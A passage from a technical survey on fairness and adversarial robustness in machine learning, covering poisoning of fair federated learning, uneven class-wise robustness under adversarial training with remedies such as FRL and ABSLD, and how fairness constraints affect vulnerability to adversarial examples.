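A third defence, weak differential privacy, did much worse. It limits the influence of each update without rejecting clients. It widened the gap on the census data by 51.7 points before any attack, and it failed to stop the attack on CIFAR-10.

Rance and Svoboda also tested a defence in which the server measures how each client's update changes the accuracy gap and rejects updates that widen it. This limited the gap's increase on CIFAR-10 to 0.3 points under attack. In another toy task, however, it rejected an honest client and lowered accuracy on that client's data to 75%. New information about a rare case can make a model less fair for a few rounds before making it fairer, and the server measured only the effect on the next round.

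### Weighting clients by their own fairness

*Fairis* takes a gentler approach that never rejects a client outright. Each client reports its equal-opportunity gap $F_k$, measured on its own data, and the server gives it the weight

$$\omega_k=\frac{\eta-F_k}{\sum_j(\eta-F_j)}$$

where $\eta$ is slightly above 1. A fairer client always gets more weight, and every client gets some. The server also limits the size of each update, because an attacker with a small weight could otherwise compensate by sending a huge one.

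Suppose two honest clients have gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 and an attacker has a gap of 0.8. With $\eta=1.01$, the weights are 47%, 41% and 12%, so the attacker has about a third of the influence that equal weighting would give. But if the honest clients' gaps are 0.6 and 0.7 and the attacker's is 0.6, the attacker gets 36%, slightly more than an equal share.

In experiments on Taiwanese credit data, attackers whose accuracy stayed within 4 points of normal lost 41% and 54% of their weight at two strengths of attack. With a still weaker attack, the attacker lost only 20%. But on Adult, where the honest clients were themselves unfair, the attacker received slightly more than an equal share at three of the four strengths. On the Taiwanese data, reducing the attacker's weight did not reliably make the honest clients' models fairer. The fairness gaps of those models stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under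 every rule tested.

The guarantees also assume that clients report their gaps honestly. An attacker willing to corrupt a model would presumably also send a false number, and *Fairis* leaves this problem to future work. Even honest reports can mislead, because the groups may be distributed differently between clients. Every client can then have a gap of zero on its own data while the combined population has a gap of 0.98.

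The rule is also less reliable for small groups, because a single decision changes their rates so much. A bank with only five good borrowers from a minority can easily show a large gap by chance and lose influence. The rule avoids excluding unusual clients, but it may still give less weight to those with few minority customers.

### A clean reference set with equal groups

The perfect filter succeeded because it had outside information about which examples were genuine. A small reference set of verified examples is a realistic substitute for that information. Some recent defences use such a set, typically with 10 to 1,000 examples, and flag training data that looks different from it. Konstantinov and Lampert's theory also suggests that a little trusted data can help.

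The usual reference set is a random sample, so it contains few examples from small groups. A random 1,000 images from Waterbirds would include about 12 waterbirds on land. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect defences built on such sets to delete minority examples much as EPIc does. They suggest balancing the set by group so that the defence has enough genuine minority examples for comparison, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from methods that use clean minority examples to set training weights. These methods kept worst-group accuracy high under random label noise. FR-Train, a fair training method, also relies on clean data.

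There seems to be no published estimate of the work needed to build a balanced set, but group sizes allow a rough one. A set of 1,000 CelebA photographs with four equal groups needs 250 photographs of blond men. Blond men make up 0.85% of the data, so finding 250 by random search would mean looking through about 29,000 photographs, which would take around 80 hours at ten seconds each. Searching only photographs labelled "blond" would reduce the number to about 4,400. A Waterbirds set of the same size and balance would require new photographs, because the training data has only 56 waterbirds on land.

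Verifying the examples may be harder than finding them. If 1% of CelebA is poison made from men with other hair colours and labelled "blond", about 1,600 poisoned images join the 1,387 genuine ones and make up more than half of the men labelled "blond". A person could reject these at a glance, but could not spot the poison in a targeted attack, which keeps correct labels and changes the images too slightly to notice. To exclude that poison, the defender would have to collect examples from a source that the attacker could not reach.

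Other data would be harder to obtain. A lender has to wait to learn whether a borrower repaid, and a hospital may need a specialist to confirm a diagnosis. Both may also face legal limits on recording the protected attribute. In federated learning, the server would need its own reference data, although the method is meant to keep data with the clients.

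## Adversarial training and unequal accuracy across classes

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples, but it protects some output classes much better than others, even when every class has the same number of training images.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within a limit $\epsilon$:

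$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum has no simple formula for a neural network, so training usually approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Make a tiny random change to each image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which shows whether raising that pixel would raise or lower the loss.
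3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta;x^t,y))\big)$$

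where $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, take ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. A pixel that moves the same way every time reaches the limit after about four steps and then stays there. Each update needs ten extra gradient calculations, so training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

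### Cats and cars

Two papers from October 2020 drew attention to the uneven results. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The table gives percentage accuracy for six of the ten classes. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, ordinary training | Robust, adversarial training |
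|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 0 | 59.2 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | 0 | 53.0 |
| Deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | 0 | 25.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 0 | 33.6 |
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 0 | 17.3 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the car class by 4 points and raised robust accuracy by 66. On the cat class, it lowered clean accuracy by 24 points and raised robust accuracy by only 17. No class became less robust, because the ordinarily trained model was not robust on any class.

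The gap in robust accuracy between cars and cats is 48 points, and 29 of those points come from images that the model gets wrong even without an attack.

How much clean disparity increases depends on the measure. The gap between the error rates for cats and cars tripled with adversarial training, from 9.5 to 28.7 points. But the error rate for cats was about six times the rate for cars both before adversarial training (11.3% and 1.8%) and after it (34.8% and 6.1%). Xu and colleagues raise the possibility that the wider gap is just a result of lower average accuracy, and they turned to theory partly to rule this out.

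*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* also found that accuracy differed more between classes after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, different network designs did well and badly on nearly the same classes, and changing the optimiser or learning rate made little difference. This suggests that the cause lies in the data. The paper's explanation is that the classes with low accuracy closely resemble another class, as cats resemble dogs. In CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 families such as people and reptiles, most mistakes were between classes in the same family.

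Difficulty in ordinary training only roughly predicts which classes will have low accuracy after adversarial training. The ordinary model was almost as accurate on deer as on horses, but the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy was 28 points lower on deer than on horses.

### A boundary that moves towards the harder class

Xu and colleagues built a simple model in which adversarial training hurts the harder class. The model has two equally common classes, each with a Gaussian distribution. The compact class is centred on $-\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the spread-out class is centred on $+\eta$ with standard deviation $K\sigma$, where $K>1$. With a single feature, a linear classifier is a boundary $t$ that assigns everything below it to the compact class and everything above it to the spread-out class.

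The average error is lowest where the two distributions have the same density, which gives

$$\frac{(t+\eta)^2}{\sigma^2}=\frac{(t-\eta)^2}{K^2\sigma^2}+2\log K$$

An attacker who can move each point by $\epsilon$ will move it towards the other class. This is equivalent to having the centres at $\pm(\eta-\epsilon)$, so the best robust boundary solves the same equation with $\eta-\epsilon$ in place of $\eta$.

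Take $\eta=2$, $\sigma=1$, $K=2$ and $\epsilon=1$. These numbers are invented, and the errors are in per cent.

| | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | −0.34 | 0.24 |
| Clean error, compact class | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Clean error, spread-out class | 12.1 | 18.9 |
| Robust error, compact class | 25.5 | 10.8 |
| Robust error, spread-out class | 25.1 | 35.2 |

The average robust error, which is the only quantity the training objective measures, falls from 25.3% to 23.0%. But the improvement comes entirely from the compact class, and the spread-out class becomes less robust than under the ordinary classifier. When the attack brings the class centres closer together, many points of the compact class lie near the old boundary. Moving the boundary away from them corrects more errors in the compact class than it adds in the other class, whose points are thinly spread.

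The average clean error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%, while the gap between the classes grows from 7 to 18 points. Lower average accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the wider gap in this model.

In the simple model, adversarial training makes the easier class more accurate on clean data, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments every class became less accurate. Xu and colleagues therefore added many weak features to the model, each helpful on clean data but small enough for an attacker to reverse. A robust classifier ignores these features, so its clean error rises on both classes, and they prove that it rises more on the spread-out class.

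### What depends on the assumptions

This result requires the unequal spread. If $K=1$, the two classes are mirror images and the boundary stays at zero. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that when two Gaussian classes are equally common and have the same shape, any loss of clean accuracy is the same for both.

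They then made one class rarer and found that adversarial training always widens the accuracy gap between the classes in this Gaussian setting. When the evidence in an example is weak, a classifier tends to guess the more common class. A robust classifier ignores evidence that an attacker could reverse, so it has less evidence to use and guesses the common class more often.

In one of their examples, each class has 4 strong features centred on ±1 and 48 weak ones centred on ±0.5. The attacker can move each feature by 0.75, and one class is 7.4 times as common as the other. The ordinary classifier is wrong less than 0.1% of the time on both classes. The robust classifier can use only the strong features, and its clean error on the rare class is

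$$\Phi\left(\frac{\log 7.4}{2\cdot\sqrt{4}\cdot(1-0.75)}-\sqrt{4}\right)\approx\Phi(2-2)=50\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. Its error on the common class stays below 0.1%.

This result depends on the Gaussian distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with Cauchy distributions, which produce extreme values much more often. If one class is rare enough, both classifiers assign every input to the common class, so adversarial training cannot widen the gap. If the centres are far enough apart, adversarial training can even narrow it.

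Their experiments gave mixed results too. On handwritten digits, the extra gap grew as one class became rarer. On CIFAR-10, it shrank to almost nothing at class ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, because the ordinary model already misclassified nearly every image of the rare class.

### Are more robust models less equal?

According to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) found in experiments that training with a larger perturbation size $\epsilon$ leads to more variation in accuracy between classes. Their remedy, Fairly Adversarial Training, adds a penalty on this variation to the training objective.

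The two-Gaussian example behaves the same way. When the attack is equally strong in training and testing, the gap in robust error is 7 points for $\epsilon=0$, 14 for $\epsilon=0.5$ and 24 for $\epsilon=1$. A general proof is harder to find. Hu and colleagues report that the proof of one theorem by Ma, Wang and Liu has a missing step and an inequality that fails for small perturbations, though this does not affect the experiments.

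*GF-Score* audits 22 published models that were designed to be robust, but does not attack them. For each image, it takes the probability that the model gives to the correct class, subtracts the highest probability for any other class, and multiplies by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$. If the result is negative, the score is zero. Under the method's assumptions, the score is a lower bound on how far an attacker would have to move the image to get it misclassified. *GF-Score* then averages the scores within each class and compares the averages.

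Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four, which again suggests that the cause lies in the data. *GF-Score* also reports that more robust models have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes, and presents this as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness.

The paper's figures support a weaker conclusion. A model that is more confident in its correct answers gets higher scores, and the gaps between its classes grow in proportion. Two of the CIFAR-10 models have almost the same robust accuracy on a standard benchmark, 73.7% and 72.9%. The first has an average score of 0.105 and a gap of 0.111, while the second has an average score of 0.488 and a gap of 0.435, so much of the difference in the gaps is probably due to confidence.

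The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, corrects for this by dividing by the average. It is mostly lower in the models with higher scores. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it falls steadily from 0.454 in the least robust of the five models to 0.299 in the most robust. More robust models often have larger absolute gaps between classes, but their weakest class also tends to score higher.

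### Changing weights and margins

The obvious remedy is to give a weak class more weight, but this can reduce accuracy on the other classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* raised a class's weight by 0.05 after every epoch in which its accuracy was below average, and lowered it by 0.05 otherwise. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but the average across all ten classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, which means the other nine lost an average of about 10 points.

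Xu and colleagues explain why weights alone may not be enough. They divide a class's robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly until someone attacks them. When they gave more weight to the boundary error of deer, it fell but the clean error of deer rose, so the change shifted errors within the class.

Their method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), therefore also changes the margin, the limit $\epsilon$ on how much training images are altered. It starts from an adversarially trained model and measures both kinds of error on 300 held-out images per class. Classes whose errors exceed the average by more than a tolerance, such as 5 points, get more weight, a larger margin (up to 16/255) or both. Training then continues, and the procedure repeats. With both changes, robust accuracy on the worst class rose from 17.3% to 30.5%,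 and the average rose from 43.6% to 47.3%. Average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

Later methods choose the weights and margins differently:

- **Worst-class adversarial training (WAT)**, by Li and Liu, minimises the robust loss of whichever class is doing worst. It does for classes what group DRO does for groups.
- **Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA)**, by Wei and colleagues, adjusts the strength of the training attack for each class. It also changes how training averages the model's parameters over time.
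- **Distance-aware fair adversarial training**, from *DAFA* (2024), takes account of which classes are similar. A hard class gains more when its boundary with a similar class moves than when its boundary with a distant one does. Cats gain more at the expense of dogs than at the expense of trucks.

DAFA explicitly moves robustness from one class to another. Dogs are also a weak class, so the method has to avoid creating a new worst class. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) introduces another method that trains for the least favourable mix of classes. Cats and deer improved clearly over standard adversarial training, while some of the strongest classes got slightly worse.

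### Sharper labels for hard classes

Zhao and colleagues change the labels instead. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1. A soft label might give it 0.8 and share the remaining 0.2 among the other classes, so training pushes the model less strongly towards the correct class.

In a first test, they softened the labels of all classes equally, sharing 0.2 of the probability among the other classes. They then reduced this to 0.05 for the hard classes and raised it to 0.35 for the easy ones. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average barely changed (52.1% to 52.4%). The other eight classes must therefore have lost about 1.5 points on average.

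The full method, anti-bias soft-label distillation (ABSLD), takes its soft labels from a larger robust model, the teacher. A setting called temperature controls how soft they are. If the teacher slightly prefers "cat" to "dog", it might give "cat" a probability of 73% at temperature 1. The same preference becomes 88% at temperature 0.5 and 55% at temperature 5. After each epoch, the method updates the temperature $\tau_k$ of class $k$ by

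$$\tau_k\leftarrow\tau_k-0.1\cdot\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

where $R_k$ is the smaller model's loss on class $k$ and $\bar R$ is the average over classes. Classes with above-average loss get sharper labels, and the rest get softer ones.

*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a smaller model when the teacher's training data is unavailable. A generator creates artificial images, and the smaller model learns from the teacher's predictions on them. FERD generates more images of the classes on which the teacher is easiest to attack. The least robust class made up 31% of the images, instead of the 10% it would have had under equal shares. FERD also directs the training attacks evenly at all the wrong classes, so that the model does not learn to resist only the most common confusions.

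In a test of the separate parts, the unequal shares raised robust accuracy from 34.6% to 38.6% on the worst class and from 54.4% to 55.1% on average, but lowered average clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

### Less error, or error moved elsewhere

The table gives percentage robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for small networks of similar design. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which does not use gradients, and is harder to resist than PGD. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and altered images. RSLAD and DFHL are distillation methods not designed to improve fairness. Zhao and colleagues reran the earlier methods, so their figures for FRL, WAT, CFA and DAFA may differ from those first published.

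| Reported by | Method | PGD, average | PGD, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Adversarial training | 43.6 | 17.3 | – | – |
| | FRL | 47.3 | 30.5 | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Adversarial training | 49.3 | 21.0 | 46.4 | 16.8 |
| | TRADES | 51.8 | 30.4 | 48.2 | 25.9 |
| | FRL | 49.1 | 31.7 | 46.5 | 28.1 |
| | WAT | 49.1 | 35.8 | 46.0 | 29.5 |
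| | CFA | 54.4 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| | DAFA | 51.9 | 35.6 | 48.1 | 29.0 |
| | RSLAD | 54.0 | 28.5 | 51.3 | 25.5 |
| | ABSLD | 54.5 | 36.5 | 50.3 | 31.0 |
| Li and colleagues | DFHL | 51.2 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 18.5 |
| | FERD | 55.1 | 38.6 | 39.3 | 19.6 |

Much of a fairness method's apparent gain can come from comparing it with a weak baseline. Under AutoAttack, FRL improves worst-class accuracy by 11.3 points over plain adversarial training, but TRADES, which is not designed for fairness, improves it by 9.1 points.

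FERD has the highest figures in the table under PGD, but AutoAttack halves its accuracy on the worst class and cuts its lead over DFHL there to 1.1 points. PGD evidently misses many weaknesses of models trained without real data.

Under AutoAttack, most of the remedies move error from some classes to others. The ten classes are equal in size, so when the worst class improves and the average does not, the other classes together must have lost as much accuracy as it gained. DAFA's worst-class accuracy is 3.1 points higher than TRADES's, with almost the same average, so the other classes lost about half a point each. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a failure on the worst class would be dangerous, as it could be with traffic signs. WAT gains slightly more on the worst class but lowers the average by 2.2 points.

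Compared with RSLAD, the method it builds on, ABSLD improves both average and worst-class accuracy under PGD. Under AutoAttack, it raises worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points but lowers average accuracy by 1.0. Adding class weights and margins to ABSLD raises worst-class accuracy further, to 35.0%, and lowers the average to 49.2%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the trade-off persists.

CFA is the exception, with higher average accuracy than TRADES and slightly higher accuracy on the worst class. But the worst-class gain is only 0.8 points, and with 1,000 test images per class, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. This uncertainty also makes it unwise to rank WAT, DAFA and ABSLD by worst-class accuracy.

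None of these methods comes close to making all classes equally robust. ABSLD's accuracy on its worst class is still 19 points below its average under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it raises robust accuracy on the worst tenth of classes from RSLAD's 3.7% to 5.6%, while the average falls from 26.5% to 25.4%.

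## How fairness constraints affect resistance to adversarial examples

Adversarial training can make a model treat classes less equally. Training for equal treatment may also make a model easier to fool with small changes to its inputs. An attacker who makes such changes doesn't need access to the training data, unlike one who poisons a fair model.

An adversarial attack succeeds only if it moves the input far enough to cross the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. If the nearest part of the boundary is 0.3 away, an attacker who can move the input by only 0.2 will fail. A fairness constraint moves the boundary, so it changes how many inputs an attacker can push across it.

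### Groups at different distances from the boundary

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, pointed out that a classifier can be equally accurate on two groups but leave one more vulnerable to attack. In their toy example, a classifier gets every point right, but an attacker who can alter each input only up to a fixed limit can change its predictions for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A second classifier also gets every point right, but the attacker can change its predictions for 30% of each group, so an audit of accuracy alone would show no difference between the two classifiers.

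They call this difference robustness bias. For a group $P$, they measure the share of examples that the model classifies correctly and that lie more than $\tau$ from the boundary:

$$\hat I_P(\tau)=\frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in P:\ d(x)>\tau,\ \hat y=y\}\big|}{|P|}$$

The distance $d(x)$ is hard to calculate exactly for a neural network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated upper and lower limits. A successful attack gives an upper limit, because the decision boundary cannot be further away than the altered image. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of an image, gives a lower limit for the averaged model.

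One study tested networks that predict a person's age group from a photograph in UTKFace, a collection of faces labelled by age, gender and race. By the smoothing estimate, photographs of Black people were less robust than the rest in every fully trained network, and photographs of Asian people were more robust. These results may partly reflect accuracy, because the summary score is the area under the curve of $\hat I_P$, which starts at the group's accuracy, $\hat I_P(0)$. The networks were right only 66% to 71% of the time. Age may also contribute, since photographs of children under 15 were more robust and those of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust.

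The estimates are imperfect. Nanda and colleagues compared them with exact distances for a linear model, on 151 groups from five datasets. Estimates from each of two attacks matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases, and estimates from smoothing matched in 101. Guessing would be right in about half. A training penalty on the difference between groups reduced the bias, though Nanda and colleagues presented this as a partial remedy.

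### Equal errors can bring the boundary closer

In *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how equalising error rates during training affects robustness. Their theorem uses Xu and colleagues' two-Gaussian model, with a compact class centred on $\mu_-$ (standard deviation 1) and a spread-out class centred on $\mu_+$ (standard deviation $K>1$).

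Ordinary training makes more errors on the spread-out class. To make the error rates equal, the boundary must be the same number of standard deviations from each centre:

$$\theta_{\text{fair}}=\mu_-+\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{K+1}$$

This is closer to the compact class than the ordinary boundary is. The best boundary under attack lies on the other side, so

$$\theta_{\text{fair}}\ \le\ \theta_{\text{ordinary}}\ \le\ \theta_{\text{robust}}$$

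The theorem requires the attack size $\epsilon$ to be at most half the distance between the centres and $K$ to be not too large. With centres at −2 and 2 and $\epsilon=1$, $K$ can be at most 3. The table adds the fair classifier to the earlier invented example, in which $K=2$. Errors are in per cent.

| | Fair | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | −0.67 | −0.34 | 0.24 |
| Clean error, compact class | 9.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
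| Clean error, spread-out class | 9.1 | 12.1 | 18.9 |
| Robust error, compact class | 36.9 | 25.5 | 10.8 |
| Robust error, spread-out class | 20.2 | 25.1 | 35.2 |
| Robust error, average | 28.6 | 25.3 | 23.0 |

Equalising the classes' clean errors raises the average robust error by 3.3 points. It also makes the classes' errors under attack unequal, whereas they happened to be almost equal with the ordinary classifier.

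Tran and colleagues attribute the effect to the average distance to the boundary, and prove that the fair classifier has the smallest average of any boundary between the two centres. But in this example the average barely changes, from 2.14 to 2.13, because the boundary moves closer to the compact class and further from the other. The share of examples that are correctly classified but within the attacker's reach changes more, from 16.8% to 19.5%. Counting those examples, as Nanda and colleagues do, is therefore a better measure of vulnerability than the average distance.

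A mild constraint has a smaller effect. If training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the difference in error rates, the boundary moves steadily as $\lambda$ grows and reaches the fair position at $\lambda=(K-1)/(K+1)$, which is one third here.

The theorem in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, a 2022 preprint by Tran, Zhu and colleagues, is less relevant to protected groups than the title suggests. The preprint states that its theory treats the protected attribute and the class label as the same thing. For a bank, fairness would then mean equal error rates for people who repay and people who default, rather than for men and women. When each protected group contains both kinds of people, equalising the groups' errors could move the decision boundary in either direction. The conflict also disappears if the two classes are equally spread out, as in Xu and colleagues' analysis.

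### Experiments with image networks

Tran and colleagues then trained neural networks on UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They penalized differences between each group's loss and the average loss, and averaged the results over ten runs. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the groups were the output classes. On UTKFace, the networks sorted faces into five ethnicities or nine age ranges, and these categories seem to have served as both groups and labels.

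As the fairness penalty grew, the networks became fairer, but they made more mistakes on clean images and more of their correct predictions changed under attack. On the UTKFace ethnicity task, boundary errors were up to 9% larger than in ordinary networks, though it is unclear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Another fairness method, which emphasizes groups with high losses, produced similar results.

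The paper also reports that fair networks had a much smaller average distance to the decision boundary. This evidence is weaker and less direct than the attack results, because the paper used the difference between the two highest predicted probabilities as a stand-in for distance. A penalty that only made the network less confident would reduce that difference without moving the boundary.

When Tran and colleagues combined adversarial training with the fairness penalty, training against larger changes to the images made the networks more robust at every fairness setting they tested. It also considerably raised the error on clean images.

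### A loss with an upper limit

To reduce the conflict, Tran and colleagues propose replacing the usual loss with the ramp loss. For a label $Y$ of −1 or 1 and a model score $f(X)$, it is

$$\ell_{\text{ramp}}=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1-Y f(X))\big)$$

Suppose the correct label is 1 and the model gives a score of −5. The logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148, but the ramp loss is only 1. With the logistic and exponential losses, a few badly misclassified examples can raise a group's average loss so much that the fairness penalty moves the decision boundary a long way to compensate. The ramp loss prevents this because it has an upper limit. In the vast majority of the paper's experiments, the ramp loss gave models that were both fairer and more robust than the standard loss did.

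Limiting the loss may harm groups that the model mostly misclassifies. The ramp loss is flat for every misclassified example, so a small change to the model does not reduce the loss on those examples, and training cannot use them to improve the model. DORO has a similar problem because it ignores the highest losses.

### Attacks that aim at the fairness gap

An attacker may also want to make a fair model unfair at test time. In *To be Robust and to be Fair*, Chai and Wang (2023) altered CelebA photographs to widen the gap between young and older people. With changes limited to 0.1, the difference in true-positive rates grew from 0.03 to 0.86. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. The later version, *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang et al., 2025), warns that existing fairness methods do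 not guarantee fair predictions when inputs change slightly.

Chai and Wang argue that defending a model's accuracy also helps defend its fairness. An attack on demographic parity raises scores in the group that already gets more positive predictions and lowers them in the other group. An attack on accuracy lowers the scores of people with a positive true outcome and raises everyone else's. Both attacks lower the score of a borrower in the disadvantaged group who would repay a loan, so training against one protects against the other.

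For a good borrower in the advantaged group, accuracy attacks and fairness attacks push the score in opposite directions. Chai and Wang still prove a link between robustness to the two attacks by comparing this borrower with a similar one in the disadvantaged group. If a fairness attack can barely change the disadvantaged borrower's score, an accuracy attack can change the advantaged borrower's score only by a limited amount. But this limit includes a term that grows with the distance between the two borrowers and with the square root of the number of features. Photographs have many thousands of pixel values, so for them the term may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

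### A parity budget in adversarial training

Rivas and Frank tested protected groups directly. They used logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units on 45,222 records from Adult, a census dataset on income. The models did not receive sex as an input, but the researchers used it to measure and constrain the gap between men and women. The attacker could change only six numeric fields, such as age and working hours, each by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

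Their method combines PGD adversarial training with a parity budget $\tau$. It requires the difference $q$ between the average predicted probabilities for men and women, measured on attacked records, to satisfy $q^2\le\tau$. A budget of 0.015 therefore allows a difference of about 12 percentage points. Each training step minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,(q^2-\tau)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\max(q^2-\tau,\,0)^2$$

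where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked records. After each epoch, $\lambda$ rises if the model is over budget and falls towards zero if it is under. The second multiplier, $\mu$, doubles when a violation does not shrink quickly enough. The budget applies to probabilities and does not guarantee a limit on the gap in final decisions.

The table shows results under the strongest attack, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy, in per cent, is the average of the accuracies on high earners and low earners. The other columns give the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

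| Training | Logistic: balanced accuracy | Logistic: positive predictions | Logistic: true-positive rate | Network: balanced accuracy | Network: positive predictions | Network: true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.1 | 23.9 | +14.0 | 62.8 | 24.2 | +6.4 |
| PGD, no budget | 71.9 | 19.2 | +16.1 | 74.2 | 18.9 | +9.9 |
| PGD, τ = 0.025 | 70.7 | 15.4 | +9.8 | 73.1 | 14.8 | +1.8 |
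| PGD, τ = 0.020 | 69.2 | 11.9 | +3.0 | 72.1 | 12.2 | −3.3 |
| PGD, τ = 0.015 | 67.3 | 9.2 | −2.7 | 71.1 | 9.6 | −9.8 |
| PGD, τ = 0.010 | 65.3 | 6.3 | −8.1 | 69.9 | 7.3 | −14.3 |
| PGD, τ = 0.005 | 59.0 | 0.3 | −19.9 | 67.0 | 2.9 | −22.5 |

Without adversarial training, the attack widened the parity gap by 4.9 points in logistic regression and 5.6 points in the network. PGD training removed 86% and 89% of that increase, respectively. But most of the gap was already present on clean data, where PGD training hardly changed it. For logistic regression, it was 19.0 points with ordinary training and 18.5 with PGD training.

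With $\tau=0.015$, the gap under attack was about half as large as with PGD training alone. Balanced accuracy fell by 4.6 points for logistic regression and 3.1 for the network, but both models still did better under attack than those trained with ERM. On clean data, they did worse than the ERM models by 7.3 and 4.0 points, respectively. The tightest budget lowered logistic regression's balanced accuracy below that of ERM even under attack.

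Most of the improvement in parity came from giving men fewer positive predictions. On clean data, with $\tau=0.015$, logistic regression's positive rate fell by 8.4 points for men and rose by 1.0 point for women.

### Why the true-positive rates reversed

As the budget tightened, high-earning women became more likely than high-earning men to get a correct positive prediction. Rivas and Frank explain this with an identity. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the shares of men and women who are high earners, and write TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. The gap in positive predictions is then

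$$\pi_0(\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1)+(1-\pi_0)(\text{FPR}_0-\text{FPR}_1)+(\pi_0-\pi_1)(\text{TPR}_1-\text{FPR}_1)$$

The last term comes from the difference in incomes. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, and a model has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5% for both sexes. The model satisfies equalised odds but makes positive predictions for 21.5% of men and 10.5% of women. The first two terms are zero, and the last is 0.2 × 0.55, the whole 11-point gap.

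Demographic parity requires the other terms to cancel the last one. If the false-positive rates stay at 5%, one solution is to lower the men's true-positive rate to 30% and raise the women's to 80%. Both groups then have a positive rate of 12.5%, but the equal-opportunity gap grows from 0 to 50 points in women's favour. The model could instead produce more false positives for women. Either way, it no longer satisfies equalised odds.

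The budget at which the reversal occurs is uncertain. Near the crossing, the difference in true-positive rates varied by about 5 points between runs, and it crossed zero in only 18 of 24 individual sequences of budgets. The model may therefore violate equal opportunity there even if the average difference is small.

### When fairness costs robustness

The two sets of experiments make different comparisons. Tran and colleagues mainly compare ordinary training with and without a fairness penalty, and find that the penalty makes models more vulnerable. Rivas and Frank add a parity budget to adversarial training, and find almost no extra vulnerability. The attack lowered logistic regression's balanced accuracy by 2.1 points without the budget and by 1.8 points with $\tau=0.015$. For the network, the losses were 3.3 and 3.2 points. Nearly all of the reduction in accuracy from the parity budget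 already appeared on clean data.

Distance to the boundary could explain both results. In the Gaussian example, equalising errors moves the boundary into the compact class, where points are crowded together. On Adult, the budget mainly turned positive predictions for men into negative ones, which may have moved the boundary to where there are fewer people. With the budget, the attack changed 2.4% of logistic regression's correct predictions for men, down from 3.3% without it. For women, who got slightly more positive predictions, the share rose from 0.7% to 1.1%.

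The evidence that fairness and robustness are compatible is still thin. It comes from one dataset, two small models and three runs. The attack used in training was also weak. It took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it could move a field by at most 0.1 standard deviations, a third of the limit in the strongest test. The attacker could also produce inconsistent records, for example by changing a person's years of education but not their education level.

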